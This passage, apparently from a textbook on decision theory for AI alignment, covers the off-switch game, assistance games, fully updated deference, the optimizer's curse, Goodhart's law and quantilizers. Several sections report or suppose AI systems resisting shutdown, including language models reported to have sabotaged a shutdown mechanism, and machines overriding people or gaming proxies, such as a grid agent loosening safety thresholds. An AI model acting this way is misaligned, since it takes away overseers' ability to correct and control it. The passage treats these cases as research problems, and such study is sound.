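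Paul thinks people cannot know what some experiences are like until they have them. If the value of becoming a parent depends on what it is like, someone without children cannot assign it a utility. Parenthood may also change what she cares about most, so even if she fully knew both her present and future utility functions, she would not know which to use. Paul suggests she could instead decide based on whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become.

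The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that people can treat their ignorance as uncertainty about their own utilities. A prospective parent could use other parents' reports to assign credences to several utility functions, and then average over them. Paul objects that deciding by such statistics means setting aside one's own point of view on one of the most personal choices of one's life. This may be a reason to dislike the method, but it does not show that the expected value is undefined. A more practical difficulty is that a prospective parent may not know which parents resemble her.

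Pettigrew's reply, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is to treat a person's past, present and future selves like members of a group and take a weighted average of their utilities. This does not settle whether present or future preferences should count.

Suppose the owner now holds the naturalist's values but would come to hold the firm's if she cut everything. We ignore her past selves and let w be the weight on her future self.

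- Cutting everything scores 0 for her present self and 12 for her future self, so its average is 12w.
- Leaving the forest scores 10 for both, so its average is 10.

She should therefore cut everything only if w is above 5/6. Giving her present self some weight reduces her incentive to become someone who is easily pleased, but doesn't remove it. If the new values gave cutting everything a score of 30, a weight of just over 1/3 on her future self would be enough to justify doing so.

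It also requires a common scale for comparing the selves and a way to set their weights. How much weight to give past selves is especially puzzling. A woman of fifty who wanted to be a ballerina when she was six does not seem to have even a weak reason to take lessons now. A past self who gave up a great deal for a shared project may have a better claim, but it is hard to put a number on its strength.

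Some changes in preference are temporary, as when a person gives in to temptation. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that preferences between options can misrepresent a person's more basic desires, and that it can then be rational to act against those preferences. She also argues that the standard requirements of decision theory bind only people who want their choice dispositions to stay stable over time. Her view helps an owner who is briefly tempted by a high timber price, but it helps less if living beside the felled hillside would change the owner's basic desires too.

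### Refining values without replacing them

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) sets transformative changes aside and studies an agent that works out its existing commitments in more detail. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and at first can think only of fighting over it or dividing it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

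Suppose the council values cutting part of the forest at 6.5, then considers whether to cut the north slope or the south slope. It expects to learn on reflection that one is worth 8 and the other 5, but does not yet know which. If it would be equally likely to cut either slope without reflecting, the expected value is still 6.5. After reflecting, it can choose the slope worth 8, a gain of 1.5. London and Mohseni prove that when refining an agent's best option uses no time or other resources, it always has positive expected value if the agent thinks the more detailed versions might differ in value. If refinement does use resources, and each round is expected to add less than the one before, the agent should stop when the expected gain falls below the value of the resources used.

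Part of this gain comes from noticing new options, since the arborist presumably wanted the seeds all along. The method can still help when an agent cannot compare its values, because reflection may reveal an option that is best on all of them. The council would then not need to weigh its candidates against each other.

The theorem assumes that the value the agent now assigns to an option equals the value it expects to assign afterwards, just as the earlier argument for reflection required the council to trust its future credences. The theorem therefore gives the council no reason to spend a month with a naturalist if doing so will simply make it fonder of trees.

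## Deferring to someone who may know better

The steward can tell the forest owner what he plans to do and let her stop him, so he does not have to work out her values on his own. Even if she cannot describe what she wants in general, she can recognise a plan she would hate.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot in this arrangement would let the person it serves switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, even if the goal is harmless. As Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The problem has since appeared in practice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites tests in which several leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish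 a task.

### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the person. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants to maximise her utility, and it has three options:

- Act at once, for a utility of U.
- Switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, for a utility of U, or switches the robot off, for a utility of 0.

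Suppose the person is rational, so she allows the action if U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

1. Waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is not, which is max(U, 0).
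2. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0.
3. The same is true of the averages, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.
4. If U might be negative, waiting sometimes does better than acting and never does worse. If U might be positive, the same is true of waiting compared with switching off.

This is close to Good's theorem, because the person's answer gives the robot free information about U. Suppose the steward thinks there is a 90% chance that the owner's values match the human-use candidate and a 10% chance that they match the ecosystem candidate. Compared with leaving the forest, cutting everything gains 10 points in the first case and loses 10 in the second. Cutting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, while asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because he then cuts only if the owner wants him to.

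The result depends on the person's decision being connected to U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth only some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot that believed she did this would have no positive reason to wait.

### Booking a hotel

Stuart Russell illustrates the theorem with Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Neth compares this with a case where Rob is more confident and the range is −10 to 90.

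| | Range −40 to 60 | Range −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alice would like the hotel | 60% | 90% |
| Average utility if she would like it | 30 | 45 |
| Average utility if she would not | −20 | −5 |
| Value of booking without asking | 10 | 40 |
| Value of deferring to her answer | 18 | 40.5 |
| Value of deferring if the answer is wrong with probability e | 18 − 26e | 40.5 − 41e |
| Error rate at which deferring stops paying | 31% | 1.2% |

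If Alice's answer is always right, deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 in the first case and 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 in the second. Rob should defer in both cases, but gains much less from it when already confident.

Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose he gets the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. In the first case, Rob loses a fraction e of the 18 points. There is also a probability of 0.4e that he books a hotel she dislikes, which is worth −20 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e. The same calculation for the second case gives 40.5(1 − e) − 0.5e = 40.5 − 41e.

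Neth concludes that an agent that is uncertain about a person's preferences will not always defer to that person. Rob will book without asking if he is confident enough, however small the error rate. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because deferring requires Rob to obey the answer as well as hear it. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68 in the second case. Hearing the answer while being free to ignore it is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel even if Alice seemed to refuse.

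Ignoring Alice may be the right decision if Rob's confidence is justified. Neth accepts this but points out that deference then depends on Rob's prior. The off-switch game appealed to designers because they would not have to specify a person's values exactly. If they have to specify the right prior over those values instead, the task may be just as hard. The danger is greater when the robot can do something irreversible. In another of Russell's examples, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it were confident enough in the plan and had some doubt about people's answers, it would go ahead without asking.

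Rob might also avoid asking because it doubts that it will update correctly, or for another of the reasons that can make an agent refuse free information. Neth sees a general dilemma in trying to prove that machines will defer. A proof may be possible under strong assumptions about how machines reason, but real machines may not satisfy those assumptions. Weaker assumptions cover more machines, but much less can be proved from them.

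### Two kinds of mistake

A person can make two kinds of mistake: refusing a good plan or approving a bad one. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot needs only five numbers to choose its best option, whatever its beliefs about U:

- g, the probability that the plan is good
- G, the average gain from a good plan
- L, the average loss from a bad plan
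- a, the probability that the person approves a good plan
- r, the probability that she rejects a bad plan

Value of deferring = g × a × G − (1 − g) × (1 − r) × L

Acting at once is worth g × G − (1 − g) × L. Deferring is therefore better than acting if (1 − g) × r × L is greater than g × (1 − a) × G, that is, if the expected loss the person prevents is greater than the expected gain she mistakenly blocks. In the second hotel case, Alice can prevent an expected loss of at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, while blocking every good booking would lose an expected gain of 40.5. If she wrongly refuses more than about 1.2% of good hotels, Rob should not defer, even if she never approves a bad one. But if she never refuses a good hotel, deferring is at least as good as booking at once, no matter how many bad ones she approves.

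Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken person as someone who is rationally trying to minimise her own utility. Benavoli and colleagues object that this is unrealistic and that the robot in this model never learns her preferences. The first objection does not affect the formula, because with only two possible answers a mistake always means choosing the worse one. To address the second, which is more serious, Benavoli and colleagues let the robot learn from the person's stated preferences. They prove that if her rationality is limited, the robot will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function, which a robot that works with a single best estimate does not do.

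They also point out that a person may seem irrational because she cannot compare two options. If the forest's owner has no view on whether the income or the trees matter more, but the steward insists on an answer, she may choose differently on different days. The steward could mistake this for carelessness and become less willing to defer to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

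Advantage of waiting = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how fast the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U. She corrects the robot when she overrules what it would have done by itself. The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections carry information, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were random. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child turn it off, because its own estimate of what to do is fairly reliable and the child's decisions are weak evidence of whether the car is doing the right thing.

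Designers could encourage deference by making the robot less certain, but this can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives an imperfect signal of what each customer wants. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Additional uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

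### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

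| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This gives an expected value of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user makes the same choices when asked, and the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore does best by acting without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

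Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other does, that side can decide alone without loss. But giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, the system has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. One type of code is worth 1, −2 and 3 on these versions respectively, and the other is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time, which has an expected value of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run the first type without asking and ask only about the second. She can then block the second type only on version 1.0, where it is worth −5, and the expected value rises to 4/3.

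In these examples, the assistant's silence is useful because it lets the user infer which type of code the assistant has when it does ask. If the assistant could tell her everything it had observed, it could always defer without any loss. But when it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more possible message can change the best plan from always asking to almost never asking.

A less sophisticated user might not infer anything from the assistant's decision to ask. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a user more information can make the result worse, so an assistant trying to help her may have a reason to keep her less informed.

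### Repeated choices and costly questions

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines a version of the game that lasts for many rounds. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds in which to help, and the person responds to its first proposal by telling it to shut down. The robot learns that the proposed action was bad, but another might be good, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and makes a different proposal in the next. Freedman and Gleave solve this by letting the person also answer "wait". If she tells the robot to shut down when she could have told it to wait, it can infer that none of its other actions would help either, so it has no reason to stay on.

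Long plans are another difficulty because people find them hard to evaluate and may reject good ones by mistake. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but each question takes up the person's attention. A household robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be almost useless. In the hotel example, Rob should ask only if the interruption lowers the payoff by less than 8 points in the first case or 0.5 in the second. A robot that accounts for this loss will therefore sometimes act without asking, though it may still shut down when told to.

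A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's article doubts that approving small steps would be safe, because people asked to approve individual bits of data that a machine sends over the internet could not tell what the whole message would do. Freedman and Gleave are more optimistic about how their robots fail. Most of the robots pause or seek more information, and they are unlikely to carry out a plan that the person has just rejected.

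### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple example of an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. The machine can learn about this function from anything she does, including her requests, corrections and ordinary work. The machine may have reason to ask questions, or to begin with tasks that would be useful whatever she wants.

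Finding the best strategy in such a game is usually computationally intractable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which it is much easier. The person chooses her first move partly to reveal her goal, and the robot interprets the move knowing this, so a single step removes its uncertainty about her goal. A robot that assumed she was only carrying out her task could not distinguish two goals that call for similar moves.

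*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a much larger assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person can see a plan of the house to be built, but the assistant cannot. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain 1 point each time a block is correctly placed or removed, and lose 1 point for each mistake.

A standard learning algorithm did badly at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building. In their own method, a neural network predicts the house and the person's next actions, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does.

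They compared the result with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper. Each assistant worked with a simulated person on 1,000 houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained on the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

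Real players rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. Players were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It used the correction as evidence about her goal, as an agent should under the theory. But this game has no off switch, so the experiment is much better evidence that such assistants are useful than that they would accept being shut down.

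*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to assistants based on language models. The system keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. Before asking a question, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify the question. In a test on planning household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

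In a separate question-answering task, users could correct the system after it answered. The system often concluded that asking first had no advantage over answering and being corrected. Answering first is sensible when a mistake is easy to correct, but once the steward had felled the trees, the forest's owner could not undo the mistake.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's only source of information about U is the person's decision to press the switch. If it had another, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources among the conditions for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are sufficiently rational.

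The essay *updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose a machine thinks that two utility functions are equally likely to be correct, and that people know which one is. Its best plan for each function would score 10 on that function and 0 on the other. If it shuts down, people will pursue the correct function less skilfully and score 7.

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
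| Choose one function and pursue it now | 5 |
| Shut down and leave the matter to people | 7 |
| Stay on, learn which function is correct, then pursue it | 10 |

If the machine had only the first two options, it would shut down. But it can do better by staying on to learn from people and then acting on its own. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it has no reason to defer. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being shut down today. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that an agent that learns a person's preferences will eventually stop accepting correction.

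This would be harmless if the machine were certain to learn the correct utility function, but all the functions it considers might be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When they try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red and fills the universe with red paperclips. It cannot discover its mistake by asking questions, because it gives no probability to anything else people might want.

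*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a machine can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if the reward functions it considers contain programming errors. Carey thinks researchers should also consider systems whose obedience depends on less than an entire prior, such as one small module that they have checked.

*Updated deference* argues that designers could not preserve deference by making the machine believe it cannot learn any more. If people's behaviour reveals nothing about which function is correct, the machine has no reason to expect them to pursue it well. If their behaviour does well on all the remaining functions, the machine can probably find a plan that does even better on all of them. If no observation could help, the machine will maximise the average, as the council did when it had nothing more to learn.

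In his replies in the Astral Codex Ten article, Stuart Russell says a machine could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior ruled out the correct one. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if the prior ruled out the exactly correct function, one that gave people 99.9% of the possible utility would probably serve them far better than their own efforts. He adds that staying switched on to observe is itself an action, which the machine should propose to people first unless doing so is guaranteed to be harmless.

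Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute raised the objection, answers that a machine can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when it expects to lose more than it gains by gathering further evidence, and by then its average utility function may still be far from what people value. He agrees that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But if designers got the rule slightly wrong, the machine would not let them correct it.

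Astral Codex Ten identifies the main disagreement as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. Yudkowsky has the stronger case, because preventing this takes both a broad prior and a correct account of how people's behaviour relates to their values. If the steward believes the owner's protests about the trees are only politeness, she can protest every day without changing his mind. Similarly, the commenter on Freedman and Gleave's article argues that a machine can cope with irrational people if it knows exactly how they are irrational, but not if it is wrong about this.

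Other proposals rely less on uncertainty. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a request to shut down is a credible signal of what a person wants, and an agent that cares about respecting her preferences will probably care whether it obeys. This reason to obey could remain after the agent has finished learning, but only if it has learned to care about the right thing.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead changes the agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The new goal scores each action by the value it would have if the agent rejected the update, then adds a small bonus if the agent accepts the update. The agent considers only its immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its current goal. Since accepting an update adds the bonus without lowering the rest of the score, the agent accepts it even if it is certain about its original goal.

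Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, which means giving up the Continuity axiom. No amount of success at other tasks could then compensate for disobeying the instruction. The robot would still have to learn that the person prefers shutdown when, and only when, she asks for it, which they admit is hard to do from data about her preferences.

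## Limiting optimisation when value estimates are unreliable

An agent that cannot ask anyone what is desirable, or has nothing left to ask, must act on its own estimates of value. Some will be too high and others too low. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overestimated, and the problem gets worse as it compares more options.

### The optimizer's curse

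*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Suppose several options are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate will, on average, seem to be worth more than 0.

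| Number of options | Average estimate for the best-looking option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the council compared 1,000 plans for the forest, each truly worth 5, the best-looking one would seem worth about 8.2. The council would choose that plan over partial cutting, even if it knew for certain that partial cutting was worth 6.5.

Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. The agent chooses option c, but option b has the highest true value.

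1. Since b is the best option, μ_b is at least as large as μ_c. Therefore V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b.
2. Since c has the highest estimate, V_c is at least as large as V_b. Therefore V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.
3. The estimate for b is unbiased, so V_b − μ_b is 0 on average. The average of V_c − μ_c, the agent's disappointment, is therefore at least 0.

The average disappointment is above 0 if errors might make some other option look better than b. It is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the agent is then more likely to pick the best one. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best 73% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. Disappointment is also smaller when the estimates share the same errors. If every plan depends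 on one forecast of timber prices, a mistake in the forecast raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it has less effect on which plan the agent picks.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. Suppose the true values of options of this kind follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate adds a normal error with variance σ². By Bayes's rule, the probability density of the true value μ, given the estimate V, is proportional to

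exp[−(μ − m)²/2τ²] × exp[−(V − μ)²/2σ²]

This is also a normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak, where (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives

Corrected estimate = m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

The fraction in brackets is less than 1, so the correction, which statisticians call shrinkage, moves every estimate towards the prior mean, and moves it further when errors are large. If the model is right, the agent should no longer expect disappointment, because the corrected estimates already account for all the evidence it used to choose.

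If the options have the same prior and equally large errors, all the estimates shrink by the same fraction and stay in the same order. The agent makes the same choice but expects less from it. Shrinkage can change the choice if the errors differ in size. Suppose the council's prior for forest plans has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. An experienced forester's plan has an estimate of 8 with an error variance of 1, and a new consultant's plan has an estimate of 10 with an error variance of 16. The corrected estimates are 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4 for the forester's plan and 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6 for the consultant's, so the council should choose the forester's plan.

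The order can also change if the errors do not follow the assumed model. Suppose the council's estimates usually have an error variance of 1, but one in a hundred is a typing mistake that could be any number up to 1,000. An estimate of 60 is then almost certainly a typing mistake and gives almost no information about the plan. The council should value that plan at about 5 and rank it below a plan with an estimate of 8, whereas the formula would value it at 49.

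Ben-Haim asks where the agent would get these probability distributions. One answer is a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the options themselves. If the estimates for many plans have a variance of 5 and the errors have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 4. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did an article the statistician co-wrote that appeared a year later. But *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) finds that shrinkage works best when the prior is correct and overcorrects when true effects are larger than the prior implies. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction also depends on what the decision-maker wants, such as an accurate estimate for the winning option or low regret.

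### Measures that leave something out

An agent's value function may also be wrong about a whole class of options, perhaps because it leaves out something that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a robot that maximises a proxy, which is a substitute for what a person really wants. The person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Their model makes three main assumptions:

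- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes.
- Resources are limited, and having more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- The robot keeps the same proxy forever and eventually pushes it as high as it will go.

As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. So if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

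One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, that revenue and engagement each start at 3, and that diversity and well-being each start at 6.4. The four attributes then add up to 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, this total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each at 7.07 and the other two are at 0.

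The main theorem is that optimising any such proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level if two further conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Without compactness, the robot could maximise some proxies and still keep returning to states above a certain level of utility.

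Compactness is plausible when each attribute gives diminishing benefit per unit of resources as it grows. The second condition is easier to doubt. In the website example, the loss is limited because well-being cannot fall below 0, but a forest plan that omitted the safety of the village's drinking water could do far more damage. The theorem concerns what happens eventually, so large gains are still possible early on.

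Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can avoid the loss if the robot holds constant every attribute that the proxy omits. This is difficult when nobody has a list of them. The person can also keep updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. That works if the robot changes the world slowly, does not waste resources and does not interfere with the updates.

### What a very high score is evidence of

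Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Whether this is true depends on how the errors in the measure behave at extreme scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error. If both are normal with mean 0, then for a high threshold m

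Average of G when M is above m ≈ [(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)] × m

Here a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. When c is 0, the fraction is the same as in the shrinkage formula. Options with higher scores are then still better on average, but by less than the difference in their scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, which ensures that the fraction is positive. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so options with higher scores are worse on average.

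Errors can also have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error determines whether pushing the score too far is useless or harmful. If true values rarely reach extremes but errors often do, almost every extremely high score results from a large error. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a case in which large errors tend to go with low true values. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the average true value to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies results of this kind to AI training, where the objective is at best a proxy for what the designers want.

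A measure can work well on ordinary options and still fail on the options it scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a system that can give any of three answers to a question. Each answer's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which is strongest in answer C.

| Answer | How often the system normally gives it | True quality | Score |
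|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Anyone who checked the score on the system's normal answers would find that the better answer usually scores higher. But a system that maximises the score will always give answer C, the worst of the three.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a highly capable agent with a fixed measure of outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and tries to minimise the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which could lead to a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid this particular trick, but not every trick in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a safe measure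 must contain at least this much information about what the designers want:

Information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D depends on how much better the result must be than what the agent would achieve with an arbitrary objective. If safety requires an average score of 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the measure must then contain at least 2.3 billion bits. Because the designers do not know which outcomes will be possible, they have to identify a great many safe ones, which takes this much information.

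The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but the groups must still be independent. Human values have much more structure, since a person who objects to a blackout in one city will object to one in another. The theorem therefore gives a reason for concern, but not a realistic estimate of how much information designers would need.

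Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which favours restraint. However little information the designers can provide, there is some measure and some limited degree of optimisation that beats acting without any information, unless all the best uninformed policies are sure to turn out equally good. The result does not provide a method for finding the right degree.

### Settling for good enough

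In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon suggested that people often choose by satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that reaches that level. This can save time and effort. Suppose plans for the forest arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and the council loses 0.2 points for each plan it assesses. If its best plan so far is worth t, assessing one more raises the expected value of its best plan by (10 − t)²/20. This equals 0.2 when t is 8, so the council should accept the first plan worth at least 8.

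A council that does this is still maximising, since it has only included the cost of searching. Philosophers disagree about whether satisficing can be rational when there is no such cost. Michael Slote argued in the 1980s that it can, since someone content after a good lunch may reasonably turn down a snack he would enjoy. Philip Pettit replied that a person who thinks one option is better, and can have it just as easily, has no reason to choose the other. Pettit's reply is convincing if the person's judgement is reliable. If it isn't, the option he rates higher may not be better, which gives him a different reason not to insist on it.

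But satisficing does not specify which of the acceptable options to take. In the three-answer example, a required score of 0.6 rules out B and leaves A and C. Picking between them at random gives an average quality of 0.65, below the 0.74 of the system's normal answers. A satisficing agent might even build a maximiser to do its work, because that would be an effective way to reach the required level.

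Ben-Haim describes a more cautious version, robust satisficing, in which the agent picks the option that could withstand the largest errors and still be good enough. The agent scores each option by dividing its margin above the required level by the typical size of its error. If the council requires a value of 6, the forester's plan scores (8 − 6)/1 = 2 and the consultant's scores (10 − 6)/4 = 1, so the council chooses the forester's plan. The council doesn't need a prior for this, but the result depends heavily on the required level. If the council required 9, only the consultant's plan would have any margin.

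### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a rule for choosing among good options. The agent starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. Taylor called such an agent a quantilizer. If q is 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions that the base distribution includes.

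Suppose each action a has a hidden, non-negative cost c(a) that the agent's value function omits. D(a) is the probability of a in the base distribution, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes a.

1. The quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the base distribution, so it divides the remaining probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
2. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all actions gives Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

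The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs are. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions can have at most ten times the expected cost, and one that picks from the top 1% at most a hundred times. The rule also gets the most estimated utility of any rule with the same guarantee. To guarantee that the expected cost will be at most t times the base level, whatever the costs are, an agent must never make any action more than t times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Within that limit, it gets the most estimated utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it can, which is what this rule does.

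In the case of the three answers, the average score keeps rising as q falls, but the average quality rises and then falls.

| Fraction q | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Moderate restraint does best here, but nobody could choose the right q from the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that, when turned, seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from.

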